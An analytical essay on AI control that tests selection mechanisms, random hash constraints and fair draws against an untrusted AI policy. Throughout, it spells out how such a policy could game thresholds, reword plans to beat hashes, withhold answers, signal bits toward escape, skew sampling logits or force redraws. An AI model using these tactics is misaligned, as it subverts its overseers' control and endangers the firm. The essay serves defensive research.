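The principal also has to know how good the options tend to be. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a reading list on the subject, notes that with a single agent and no knowledge of this distribution, no rule can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of what it would get alone. The list includes a rule that does guarantee a fixed fraction without that knowledge, by having several agents compete, when the agents are similar and fully informed. This might work with several AI policies, but if they are copies of the same model, they may all favour the same supplier.

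The most serious safety problem is that the principal has to measure the proposal's value correctly. If the scorer measures only savings, the theorem covers only savings. Suppose the harmful plan saves 30%, more than any other, and the policy submits it every time. The firm gets the full savings it would have got by searching alone, which is more than the theorem guarantees, but the batteries catch fire. The theorem also assumes that no option is worth less than zero, so the worst outcome in the model is equivalent to doing nothing.

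This conflicts with Taylor's bound. If the policy is good at searching and the score is accurate, the firm should raise the threshold, because otherwise the policy can pick any barely acceptable plan. But if the score misses some harms, raising the threshold makes harm more likely, as when only five electricity plans pass and one of them is harmful. There may be no threshold that handles both problems well. I expect the missed harms to matter more when the worst outcome is a fire than when it is an overpriced supplier.

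The principal's task is even harder if the agent can misreport what a proposal is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who can pay to inspect options and learn their true value. She can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible rule if she inspects only the agent's proposal, or if she ignores the agent and searches alone. But if consulting the agent is free, she can get at least a third of what the best rule would give her by using whichever of two methods does better on average: inspecting the agent's proposal and applying a threshold, or picking the option that looked best before she heard from the agent. This result still assumes that an inspection reveals everything that matters.

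### When the firm can't judge a proposal

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study proposals made to someone who often can't evaluate them. A proposer sees a "basket" of possible policies (in the political sense) and puts one forward. A responder accepts it or keeps things as they are, which is worth 0 to both sides. With some probability, the responder is informed and sees what the proposal is worth. Otherwise, she knows only that the proposer chose it.

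In the paper's main example, each option has a number x, drawn at random with an average of 1. The proposer gets x and the responder gets 2 − x. About 86% of options have x below 2 and so benefit both sides. A random option is worth 1 to each side on average, so the two sides' interests are fairly well aligned.

Selection causes the trouble because, if the responder is never informed, the proposer always puts forward the option with the highest x. With K options, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. This is 1.83 for three options, which a sensible responder accepts, and 2.08 for four, which it refuses. With eight options the average is 2.72, and a responder who accepted anyway would lose 0.72 on average.

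Now suppose there are eight options and the responder is informed a quarter of the time. If she always accepted when uninformed, the proposer would often propose options that are bad for her. If she always refused when uninformed, the proposer would propose only options that benefit both sides, and she would do better by accepting. So in equilibrium she accepts about 17% of the time when uninformed. The proposer chooses an option that benefits both sides 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass.

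| How the two sides settle on an option | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer can commit to mutually beneficial options | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Random pick from the whole basket | 0.90 | 1.03 |

A random pick makes both sides better off than letting the proposer choose, because the responder no longer has to worry about why she is seeing this option. This is a good argument for random choice, but the pick has to come from the whole basket. The external mechanism picks from whatever the policy has submitted. (Drawing a constraint at random after the policy has made its proposals is another possible remedy.)

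Another difference is that the responder in the model can become suspicious and reject a proposal, while the mechanism accepts any plan that clears the threshold. This prevents the gridlock, but it gives the policy no reason to avoid plans with harms that the scorer can't detect.

A more capable proposer can leave both sides worse off. In a version where the proposer searches for options over time, Ali and colleagues found that doubling the rate at which it finds them, from 3 to 6 per unit of time, reduced its own gain by 44% and the responder's by 35%. A faster proposer can wait for options that suit it better, so the responder trusts it less. Informing the responder more often helps both sides up to a point, mainly because more proposals pass.

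### Asking for a longer list

The firm could require the policy to submit several plans. Ali and colleagues also examine this case. If their uninformed responder accepts, she picks at random from the list, which is roughly how the mechanism chooses among plans that pass.

Requiring a second option can help quite a lot. When the responder is never informed and the proposer has to offer two options, the proposer offers its two favourites. The average x falls by a half, and the responder is willing to accept when there are up to six options in the basket, rather than up to three.

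But a short list can also backfire. When the responder is informed a quarter of the time and the basket holds eight or more options, she refuses every two-option list that she can't evaluate, and the overall acceptance rate falls from about a third to about a quarter. With a single proposal, the proposer must either satisfy an informed responder or exploit an uninformed one. With two, it can include one good option for the informed responder and one that suits itself. An uninformed responder refuses such a list, but the mechanism would pick from it blindly.

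In large baskets, the responder's protection depends on the share of the options that the list includes. In the example, the list has to include at least 1/e of the options (about 37%) before a random pick from the proposer's favourites stops being a bad deal for the responder. A list of three candidates from a pool of hundreds would offer little protection.

If A acceptable plans exist and the policy must submit at least m different ones to the mechanism, it can multiply any plan's chance of being chosen by at most A/m. If the firm demands 40 of the 100 acceptable electricity plans, the harmful plan's chance can rise from 1% to at most 2.5%, and the favoured supplier's from 20% to at most 50%. If the firm demands 80, the limits are 1.25% and 25%.

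The firm probably doesn't know how many acceptable plans exist. If it demands 80 and there are only 60, an honest policy will fall short, and a dishonest one can pad the list with reworded duplicates. The problem is much easier when the number is known. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, note that a principal who is fairly sure that three projects exist can refuse to choose any unless she sees three, and then take her favourite.

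Their main results are for a principal who doesn't know the number. The agent can hide projects but can't invent them, and the principal wants to limit how much she could lose compared with knowing everything. If she has to choose one of the proposed projects, the agent proposes only its favourite, so she needs to be able to refuse. When the agent proposes a single project, the best rule is for her to accept it for certain if it is good enough for her. Otherwise she accepts it with a probability that falls as the agent's gain from it rises.

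When the policy can propose several plans, the rule picks among them with unequal odds, set so that the policy never loses by adding another plan. Suppose plan A is worth 1 to the policy and plan B is worth 0.4, but the firm much prefers B. If the policy proposes only A, the firm accepts it half the time, so the policy can expect 0.5. If the policy proposes both, the firm can pick A one time in six and B the rest of the time. The policy still expects 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the firm usually gets the plan it prefers. Guo and Shmaya show that allowing up to two proposals is enough to get the full benefit in the worst case.

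An equal-odds draw has the opposite effect. If a policy has a favourite plan, each extra plan it submits lowers the chance that the favourite is drawn, so it has a reason to leave the others out. Changing the odds as Guo and Shmaya do would remove that reason, but the firm would have to know how much the policy values each plan and give up the equal odds that make any one harmful plan unlikely to be drawn.

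### Thresholds that move

The threshold has been fixed so far, but the firm might prefer one that adjusts, since it may not know in advance whether savings of 10% are easy or impossible. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes people adjusting their standards in this way and calls those standards "aspiration levels". This is sensible when nobody is choosing the options to influence the standard, but a policy that chooses what the mechanism sees can take advantage of it.

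Suppose the firm uses the mechanism every month, each time for a similar data centre. The threshold starts at 10%. It falls by one percentage point after a month in which nothing passes, and rises by one point after a month in which more than half of the submitted plans pass. The policy favours a plan that saves only 6%. If it submits only plans too weak to pass for four months, the threshold falls to 6%, and its favourite passes in the fifth month. The policy can then keep the threshold at 6% by submitting a few failing plans alongside its favourite, so that no more than half pass.

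This closely resembles what economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, which gave managers a reason to produce less than they could. A policy that did better under a low threshold would similarly have an incentive to hold back its best plans. Holding back makes the current decision worse, so the incentive exists only if the policy takes later months into account or its training rewarded results over many months.

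Raising the threshold can also be dangerous. Suppose the policy submits only the four harmless plans that save at least 20%. They all pass every month, and after ten months the threshold reaches 20%. Only five plans can now pass, those four and the harmful one. The policy can submit all five, omitting no acceptable plan, and a fair draw will pick the harmful one 20% of the time. An auditor who checked only that month's list would find nothing wrong.

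A principal can sometimes learn from an agent's proposals. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work on repeated delegation in which the principal gradually learns how good the options are, and her average loss shrinks towards zero even when the agent plans ahead. But those results assume that similar options have similar values, and they again concern value that the principal can observe. A simpler precaution is to base any adjustment to the threshold on figures that the policy can't influence, such as the savings that the firm's own engineers achieve at comparable data centres. Submitting weak plans for four months then wouldn't change the threshold.

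## Can a randomly drawn constraint stop the policy from choosing among acceptable outputs?

A random constraint can stop the policy from choosing a dangerous output, but only if dangerous outputs are a tiny share of the acceptable ones. The constraint allows only a random sample of all possible outputs, small enough that it probably contains nothing dangerous but large enough to contain something acceptable. However cleverly the policy searches that sample, it probably won't find a dangerous output.

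In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposed using a randomly drawn constraint to get useful work out of a powerful AI system that may have goals of its own. Unlike an ordinary draw, this could help against a policy that submits only the plans it favours.

### How the constraint works

Let S be the set of acceptable outputs, meaning every text that would reach the threshold. Let D be the dangerous outputs within S, which the scorer can't tell apart from the rest. A hash function turns any text into a number, here an integer from 0 to m − 1.

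1. The mechanism picks a hash function at random from a large family.
2. The policy searches for a text that reaches the threshold and hashes to 0.
3. The selection code checks both conditions and rejects any text that fails either.

About one text in m hashes to 0. Fischer took the idea from blockchains such as Bitcoin's, where computers compete to find an input whose hash meets a target. Checking a hash is quick even when finding a suitable text is slow.

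The order of the first two steps matters. If the policy submitted its list before the mechanism picked the hash function, the constraint would only choose among the policy's favourites. The policy is allowed to know the hash function, but it must not be able to influence which one the mechanism picks. (Whether it could do so is a separate question.)

In the electricity example, 100 plans save enough and one of them is harmful. Suppose for now that there is only one way to write each plan. With m = 10, about ten of the 100 plans hash to 0, and the harmful one is among them 10% of the time. A policy that would always choose the harmful plan can therefore do so only 10% of the time. The constraint is much less effective against common options than against rare ones like this. If 20 of the plans use a supplier the policy favours, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those plans hashes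 to 0.

### The two bounds

The family of hash functions has to be "strongly universal", meaning that for any two different texts, every pair of hash values has the same probability, 1/m². Any given text therefore hashes to 0 with probability 1/m, and knowing one text's hash doesn't help predict another's. Computers can evaluate such functions efficiently, and picking one takes a number of random bits roughly proportional to the length of the output.

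Fischer proves two claims. The first is about danger. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

P(some dangerous output hashes to 0) ≤ |D| × (1/m) = |D| / m

where |D| is the number of outputs in D.

The second claim is that at least one acceptable output probably meets the constraint. Let N be the number of acceptable outputs that hash to 0. The mean of N is |S|/m. Each acceptable output adds (1/m)(1 − 1/m) to the variance, which is less than 1/m. These variances add because any two hashes are independent, so the variance of N is less than |S|/m.

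Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of a quantity landing at least a distance t from its average is at most its variance divided by t². For N to be zero, it has to miss its average by the whole of |S|/m. This gives

P(N = 0) ≤ variance of N / (|S|/m)² < m / |S|

Suppose there are 10^12 acceptable outputs, of which 10^3 are dangerous, and m is 10^7. The chance that any dangerous output survives is at most 1 in 10,000. About 100,000 acceptable outputs survive on average, and the chance that none does is at most 1 in 100,000. Other values of m trade one risk against the other:

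| Hash values (m) | Chance that a dangerous output survives, at most | Acceptable outputs that survive, on average | Chance that none survives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^7 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^10 | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | no useful limit |

The first bound holds however capable the policy is. It also takes the worst case for the policy's behaviour, counting every case in which a dangerous output survives as a failure.

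The bound applies to a single use, though. A firm that used the mechanism 1,000 times with m = 10^7, picking a new hash function each time, could face a total risk of up to 10%.

### How this relates to a quantilizer

The danger bound can also be written as

|D| / m = (|D| / |S|) × (|S| / m)

The first factor is the chance that a fair draw from all the acceptable outputs would pick a dangerous one. The second is the average number of acceptable outputs that survive the constraint. Letting the policy choose among the survivors therefore multiplies the risk of a fair draw by at most that average, which is 100,000 in the main example.

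As m approaches |S|, that number falls to about one. The policy then has almost no choice, and Fischer points out that the result approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all possible outputs. For a non-uniform base, Fischer suggests weighting the outputs so that the more probable ones are more likely to survive.

The constraint therefore can't do better than a fair draw from S. For the electricity plans, it can't get the risk below about 1% without making the mechanism likely to do nothing. Even with m at 100, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 100 plans survives if their hashes are fully independent.

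### Rewordings count as different outputs

S and D are sets of texts, and a huge number of texts can describe the same plan. Suppose the description of the harmful electricity plan has 30 places where either of two words would work, which gives about a billion versions (2^30). With m at 10^7, about 100 of them hash to 0 on average. The second claim then implies that the policy has at least a 99% chance of being able to submit the harmful plan.

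Blockchain developers call this problem "grinding". Cardano's developer page *Hash grinding* warns that an attacker who controls an input to the hash can win a draw that was meant to be fair by repeatedly changing that input until the hash gives the result they want.

A larger m can make up for this if every plan has about the same number of wordings. With a billion wordings of each of the 100 plans, m = 10^10 gives the same 10% limit on danger that m = 10 gave with one wording each. But if the harmful plan can be worded in more ways than the others, its chance of surviving rises accordingly.

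A larger m also makes the search harder. By trial and error, the policy would have to test about ten billion acceptable texts to find one that hashes to 0. Computer code would need a much larger m, since a few hundred lines can have thousands of free choices in their spacing, comments and variable names. To cancel out thousands of two-way choices, m would need hundreds of digits or more, and there is no efficient general way to search under a constraint that tight.

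I think the most serious practical problem with the scheme is that the constraint may be either too easy or too hard to satisfy. If the policy can easily satisfy it by rewording a good plan, it can usually do the same with a bad one. If rewording isn't enough, the policy has to find many substantively different plans, which may take too much computation.

One remedy is to remove the policy's freedom to reword its outputs. In the discussion under the post, Fischer raises the idea of requiring code to be in a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each program. The electricity firm could similarly ask for a form with fixed fields for the supplier, the equipment and the temperature settings, and hash only those fields. It would then have to carry out only what is in the fields, because if it also followed the policy's accompanying notes, the policy could put the harmful part there.

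Rewording also undermines the option of using a smaller m. Fischer suggests that this might be enough for a policy of limited ability, because the few dangerous outputs that survived would be too hard for it to find. Suppose that the policy needs one minute to find an acceptable output and 1,000 minutes to find a dangerous one. With m at 1,000, trial and error would take 1,000 minutes to find an acceptable output that hashes to 0 and 1,000,000 minutes to find a dangerous one that does, so a time limit of 10,000 minutes would probably rule out the dangerous output. This assumes that a tighter constraint doesn't make acceptable outputs harder to find at a faster rate than dangerous ones, which Fischer admits to not having explored in detail. But a policy that can reword its plans could find one dangerous plan in 1,000 minutes and then reword it until it hashes to 0, perhaps within seconds.

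### Choosing m

To be useful, m has to be well above |D| and well below |S|, but the firm knows neither number. Fischer calls this the key challenge and suggests estimating |S| from similar problems, such as easier ones with known solutions.

For |D|, Fischer argues that plans to take over the world are incredibly difficult to devise, so they must be rarer than acceptable ones by many orders of magnitude. That would leave a wide range of suitable values for m. The argument is plausible when the harm is world takeover and the task is easy. But if the task is hard, acceptable outputs are rare too, and the gap may be smaller. Lesser harms, such as starting a fire in a battery room, are also easier to plan and don't require a superintelligence.

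If doing nothing is much less bad than a disaster, the firm should probably choose a value of m towards the top of the range. In the numerical example, raising m from 10^7 to 10^10 would keep the risk at 1 in 10,000 even if there were a million dangerous outputs instead of 1,000. But there would then be a chance of up to 1% that no acceptable output exists.

### What if the policy says nothing?

Suppose the firm sets m at 10^10 and the policy submits nothing. There may have been no acceptable output that hashed to 0, or the policy may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it. The firm would naturally lower m and try again, but a policy can exploit this much as it can exploit a threshold that falls after poor proposals. By the time m is down to 100, an average of ten of the 1,000 dangerous outputs hash to 0, and the policy can submit one of them.

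Fischer warns that this could be very dangerous. The risk exists even if m isn't lowered, because each new hash function gives the policy another chance to get a dangerous output through. With m at 10^7, a policy that stayed silent through 10,000 draws would have up to about a 63% chance of seeing at least one hash function that allowed a dangerous output.

The union bound also suggests a precaution. Over a series of attempts, the total risk is at most

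|D| × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the values used. If the firm starts at 10^10, divides m by ten after each failure and stops for good at 10^7, the total is about 1.1 in 10,000, barely more than for the last attempt alone. So lowering m is fairly safe if the firm decides in advance where to stop, and bases that decision on something other than the policy's silence.

Fischer suggests putting the question to several different AI systems, comparing the results, and scrapping or retraining any system caught withholding an answer. This would fail if all sufficiently capable systems adopted the same strategy. Fischer thinks that would take nearly perfect coordination, because each system would have to predict which questions people could answer with the help of the other systems. Such coordination would presumably be easier for copies of the same model.

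A similar problem defeated an earlier scheme from Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which imagines a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that reports only whether the genie has found a valid solution to a problem. The owner frees a genie that succeeds, destroys one that fails and summons a new one for each question. If there are N solutions and the owner adds k random constraints, each of which half of all possible answers satisfy, about N/2^k solutions remain. By asking genies to find solutions under more or fewer constraints, the owner can find the number of constraints that leaves just one solution. The last genie has only one valid answer, so it can't pick a harmful one.

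Unlike Fischer's scheme, this one doesn't require the owner to know N beforehand. But the owner learns N from the genies, and so depends on their never failing on purpose. Commenters objected that the genies might sacrifice themselves if this helped a later genie escape. Christiano first replied that each genie would care more about its own release than about anything a later one could do, but he later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all. Fischer's version also relies on the policy's honesty unless the firm can estimate |S| without asking the policy.

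The policy can also send information by choosing whether to answer. In a comment on Fischer's post, Lucius pointed out that this choice gives the policy one bit of influence per question, and wondered whether a kilobyte (about 8,000 questions) would be enough to conquer the world. Fischer agreed that this was a concern, and thought it could be worse if the policy tricked people into asking more questions or loosening the constraint. The policy could also send information through the timing of its answers, but the mechanism can prevent that by always releasing the result after a fixed delay.

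### Are dangerous outputs really rare?

The pseudonymous writer gwern disputed the assumption that |D| is much smaller than |S|, arguing that computer systems are normally insecure and that there are vastly more ways for them to be insecure than secure. A plan can also do harm through what it leaves out.

In gwern's example, someone asks an AI for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses rented cloud computers, databases and copies of the AI that supervise parts of the work. Dozens of versions of the plan look much the same, and careful inspection finds no bad intent. But no step in the plan sets a proper password on the databases. Outsiders find them within hours and copy the AI, and soon thousands of people are using a version without its safety training. The AI could have predicted this, but password security was irrelevant to the goal of curing cancer.

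If 1% of the 10^12 acceptable outputs had a flaw like this, |D| would be 10^10. With m at 10^7, about 1,000 flawed outputs would survive. Raising m to |S| would reduce the danger only to about 1%, the same as for a fair draw.

Fischer replied that removing deliberate harm is still extremely useful, because people then have to guard only against accidents and human attackers, not a superintelligent adversary. Fischer added that the leak would have been easy to prevent by keeping the AI off the internet and not carrying out the plan on the computer that runs the AI. Gwern answered that people have connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed that the scheme can't solve that problem, and accepted that it suits only goals that most acceptable outputs would achieve without dangerous side effects.

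They also disagreed about how much harm the policy could do with a small amount of choice. Suppose two databases would suit the cancer project equally well, but one has a history of insecure default settings. gwern argued that a single two-way choice would let the policy pick the insecure one every time. Another commenter objected that if two outputs satisfy the constraint, the policy chooses between two random outputs rather than between the two databases.

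The objection is strongest when the dangerous feature is common among acceptable plans. If half of them use the insecure database, a fair draw picks it 50% of the time. A policy with two random plans to choose from can get it 75% of the time, and one with ten can get it 99.9% of the time. So gwern overstated the effect of one bit, which is a choice between two plans, but a handful of surviving plans lets the policy get a feature this common almost every time. If only one acceptable output in a billion is dangerous, ten surviving options raise the risk to only one in 100 million.

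The scheme therefore seems best suited to narrow tasks where a computer can check the answer and accidental harm is unlikely. One commenter thought it might be safe for finding formally verified mathematical proofs, and Fischer agreed that this was within reach. Fischer also proposed using it against subtle backdoors in software, which should be very rare among the valid ways to write a program. They may be, but code is also the easiest kind of output to reword. Another commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare in any task with a decisive effect on the world, because most such tasks involve technology that could be used to take over the world. Fischer sees the approach as a last resort and would much prefer that nobody built a powerful, untrustworthy optimizer.

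### Later work

There seems to be no published test of Fischer's scheme. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the problem behind the scheme the "exploitable search problem" and credits Pfau and Irving (2025). An AI asked for code or research advice can often choose among many correct answers, and a misaligned one could keep choosing those that make later attacks easier or contain hidden messages.

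The agenda calls for a simple benchmark that would reveal this behaviour, and for a protocol in which one team tries to defeat another team's solution. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on either. The agenda also suggests testing several training methods that encourage varied answers. One family, GFlowNets, trains a model to produce each answer with probability proportional to its reward.

Such methods might avoid the extensive search that a tight hash constraint requires. But they put the randomness inside the policy, where an external mechanism can't easily check it, because a single plan doesn't show whether the policy picked it at random. With a hash constraint, the selection code can verify that the plan hashes to 0.

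## Can the policy bias the random draw?

The policy can bias the draw if it can predict the random number, influence how the selection code calculates it, or get the code to draw again. Good design can rule out most of this. But chance also affects which proposals a language model writes before the draw, and the policy has much more control over that randomness.

### Randomness in the writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token v a score z(v), called a logit. A piece of software called a sampler turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token by chance. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, give the usual formula:

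P(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

The sum covers all possible tokens u. T is the temperature, which the operator normally sets. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens.

The sampler's random numbers come from outside the model, but the logits determine how much those numbers affect the choice of token. If an alternative's logit is g below the leading token's, its odds relative to the leading token at temperature T are exp(−g / T).

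| Logits behind the leader | Relative odds at T = 1 | Relative odds at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 12 |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 5 in 100,000 |

Suppose the policy is about to name a supplier in an electricity plan, and its favourite is 20 logits ahead of the only alternative. At T = 1, all of its 1,000 proposals will almost certainly name the favourite. Even at T = 2, the chance that any of them names the other supplier is only about 4%. If a proposal does name the other supplier, the policy still writes the rest of the text and can use it to explain why the favourite would be better.

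A given temperature doesn't guarantee a given amount of randomness either. If training doubled all of a model's logits, the model would behave at T = 2 exactly as it used to at T = 1. Compressing a model to save memory can have a similar effect by accident. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that a small compressed model's choices at T = 0.6 were as spread out, on average, as the original model's at T = 0.74.

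The operator could raise the temperature much further, but this affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. When Kong and Lin raised it from 0.7 to 1.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model, the model's win rate on a test of following instructions fell from 26% to 9%. Many operators also use a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 95%. If the leading token has a probability of 96%, top-p removes all the others, so the choice is no longer random.

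### Asking a model to pick at random

Language models are very bad at picking a plan at random from a list of acceptable ones, though asking them to do it might seem simpler. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that various open-weight models give to each number when asked for a random integer. In all 15 cases where Ansari could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests, the tuned version's probabilities were less uniform.

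Before tuning, the small model Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30, and only 13.5% of it would have had to move to make the distribution uniform. After tuning, the figure was 96.6%, close to the maximum possible. When Ansari started the model's reply with "Answer: ", its probability of choosing 17 rounded to 1.000. The unevenness came mostly from the models' own probabilities, and a typical top-p setting in the sampler added little.

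A policy could exploit this habit by putting the harmful plan 17th in a list of 30. It could also make other plans less likely to be drawn by putting them first or last, positions that tuned models almost never chose, or at multiples of ten, which they largely avoided. Ansari tested fairly small models that had to answer immediately, so larger ones may do better. But an ordinary random number generator passed the same test easily, so there is little reason to use a language model for the draw.

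### When the model sets its own temperature

So far the operator has chosen the temperature and top-p, although the policy could largely cancel their effect through its logits. Some newer designs also let the model choose these settings.

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoDeco, which adds two small networks to an existing language model. Before each token, one network predicts a temperature from the model's internal state, and the other predicts a top-p value from that state and the predicted temperature. The sampler uses both values, so its settings are outputs of the policy.

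Nobody knows the ideal temperature for each token, so Wang and colleagues trained the two networks indirectly. They took worked solutions to mathematics problems and adjusted the networks to make the next token of each solution more probable, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Ordinary top-p got in the way, because its sharp cutoff gives training no indication of which direction to move in. They replaced it during training with a gradual one, which multiplies the probability of a token beyond the cutoff by

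exp(−α × overshoot)

where the overshoot is how far the running total of probability has gone past the cutoff. With α at 30, a token that overshoots by 0.1 keeps about 5% of its weight.

AutoDeco raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for every model they tested:

| Model | Always the top token | Default sampling (T = 1) | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 46.1% |
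| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 56.6% | 58.1% |

These results were within about one point of what the best fixed settings achieved, even when Wang and colleagues chose those settings by looking at the test answers. AutoDeco also improved average scores on general knowledge, coding and instruction following, and added only 1–2% to the time taken, so a developer could easily adopt it for reasons unrelated to safety.

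Wang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes changed its temperature in response to plain-language requests. After some extra training, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the temperature fell for 99% of questions. But a request for no randomness at all produced only a modest drop, when the ideal temperature would have been close to zero. Wang and colleagues left this feature out of the models they released. An operator who asked such a model for maximum randomness could not be sure of getting it.

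Later work ties the settings more closely to reward. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) jointly trained how a model chooses its temperature and its tokens, using the same reward for correct answers. On one hard set of mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model got 19% right, against 15% for the best alternative method. The model learned to use higher temperatures around words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones for calculations and final answers.

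That is sensible for mathematics. In an external mechanism, though, a policy rewarded when a certain kind of plan won could learn in the same way to allow randomness in a proposal's introduction and remove it from the lines that name the supplier. A log of its average temperature would look normal. The policy wouldn't need to set its own temperature, since large gaps between logits have the same effect. None of these papers tested for anything like this.

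Keeping the controller separate from the model only partly prevents the policy from biasing the draw. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller to choose the temperature for a fixed model, which improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10.2% when answer length was limited. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) describes a similar design. In both, the controller chooses settings based on the model's internal state, so the policy still supplies the information that determines them.

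Athmaram and colleagues also used AutoDeco's two networks, but trained them to make the compressed model's probabilities match the original's. A simpler version of their method uses one fixed temperature and top-p. For one heavily compressed model, it raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark to 51%, from 34% with the developer's recommended settings. Fixed settings are safer here because the policy can't change them between tokens, but it still controls its logits. The firm therefore shouldn't count randomness in the writing of proposals as a safeguard, and should rely on the draw among finished proposals.

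### What a fair draw requires

Suppose the selection code has a list L of k acceptable plans in a fixed order, and draws position R. The draw is fair if

P(R = i | L) = 1/k

for every position i and every list that the policy could submit. In other words, all positions are equally likely, and R is independent of the list. This rules out two kinds of influence. The policy must not learn anything about R while it can still change the list, and nothing that the policy controls may go into the calculation of R.

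A programmer can easily break the second rule by accident. They might start the random number generator from the current time in seconds, which lets a policy choose the result by timing its submission. Or they might start it from a hash of the submitted list, so that auditors can repeat the calculation. If the list has 20 plans, a policy that knows the method would need to try about 20 rewordings, on average, to make its preferred plan win. This is the same "grinding" that weakens Fischer's hash constraint.

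Small errors in the arithmetic can also bias the draw. Suppose the code draws a whole number from 0 to 255, divides it by 100 and uses the remainder to pick one of 100 plans. Remainders from 0 to 55 come up three times in that range and the rest only twice, so the first 56 plans each have about a 1.2% chance of being picked and the others about 0.8%. A policy that sets the order of the plans can put its favourites among the first 56. Drawing from a much larger range makes the difference negligible.

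### Duplicates, weights and redraws

A policy can also bias the result when the random numbers are perfect. (This is true even if it leaves no acceptable plan off the list, which is a separate way to steer the outcome.)

The simplest way for the policy to bias the draw is to submit duplicates. If it enters one plan five times among 20 entries, that plan has a 25% chance instead of 5%. A form with fixed fields lets the selection code merge exact duplicates, which leaves 16 different plans with a 6.25% chance each. But the policy could avoid the merge by varying the copies slightly, for example by setting the thermostat to 24.0 degrees in one and 24.1 in the next. The firm could group similar plans, draw a group, and then draw a plan from within it. Near-copies would then no longer raise a plan's chance, but the policy would have a reason to make the other plans look alike. If 15 harmless plans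 fall into three groups and the harmful plan has a group to itself, its chance is again 25%.

Weighting the draw by score is another weakness, because a policy that can inflate a score can also change the odds. Suppose 20 plans each save 12%, but the policy gets the scorer to rate one of them at 36%. If the odds are proportional to the estimated savings, that plan's chance of being drawn rises from 5% to 14%. If the code instead uses the same exponential formula as a token sampler, with T = 1, a plan that scores just five points more than the other 19 is drawn 89% of the time. With equal odds, inflating the score of a plan that already passes doesn't change its chance of being drawn. A quantilizer does use unequal odds, but takes them from a trusted base distribution, not from scores that the policy can influence.

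Redraws are perhaps the easiest weakness to overlook. If the policy can refuse one result and have the code draw again, a favourite with a 5% chance wins with probability

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

With 13 refusals, the chance is over half. A firm wouldn't knowingly give the policy the right to refuse a draw, but the policy might have it in practice. It could report that the winning plan is impossible, or crash the selection code after any unfavorable draw. A manager who rejects a plan on the policy's advice and asks for another draw has much the same effect.

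The firm could rule out redraws and do nothing whenever the winning plan fails. Then the policy can block plans but can't immediately replace them. But if the firm tries again every month, it is still redrawing slowly. A harmful plan with a 1% chance each month has an 11% chance of coming up within a year if the policy blocks everything else. The firm could end the redraws by falling back on a plan from its own engineers, or by stopping to investigate after a couple of failures.

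None of these methods requires knowing the random numbers. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports tests of an external selection system for financial tasks, in which scripted manipulation had an overall success rate of 0.453 whether or not the random numbers were exposed.

### Committing before revealing

Cryptographers have a standard way to stop people from changing a random choice after it is made. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Neither trusts the other to report the result honestly. The simplest version of Blum's solution uses a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

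1. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x).
2. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even.
3. Alice reveals x, and Bob checks that it gives the f(x) she sent.

Bob wins if he correctly guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice can't change x after hearing the guess, because no other number gives the same f(x). The method assumes that f(x) doesn't reveal whether x is odd or even, and Blum warned that functions this secure might not exist. Blum's full protocol avoids the problem by using a function where each value Alice might send can come from two kinds of number, in equal proportions. Bob then can't do better than guess which kind she chose, and Alice can't switch between them unless she can factor a very large number.

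In the external mechanism, the selection code could pick a long random number and publish its hash before the policy submits anything. Once the policy has submitted its plans, the code would freeze the list, reveal the number and use it to choose a plan. The policy can't learn anything useful about the number from the hash, so it can't arrange the list to favor a particular plan. Auditors can check the number against the hash, so nobody running the code can change the number undetected after seeing the list.

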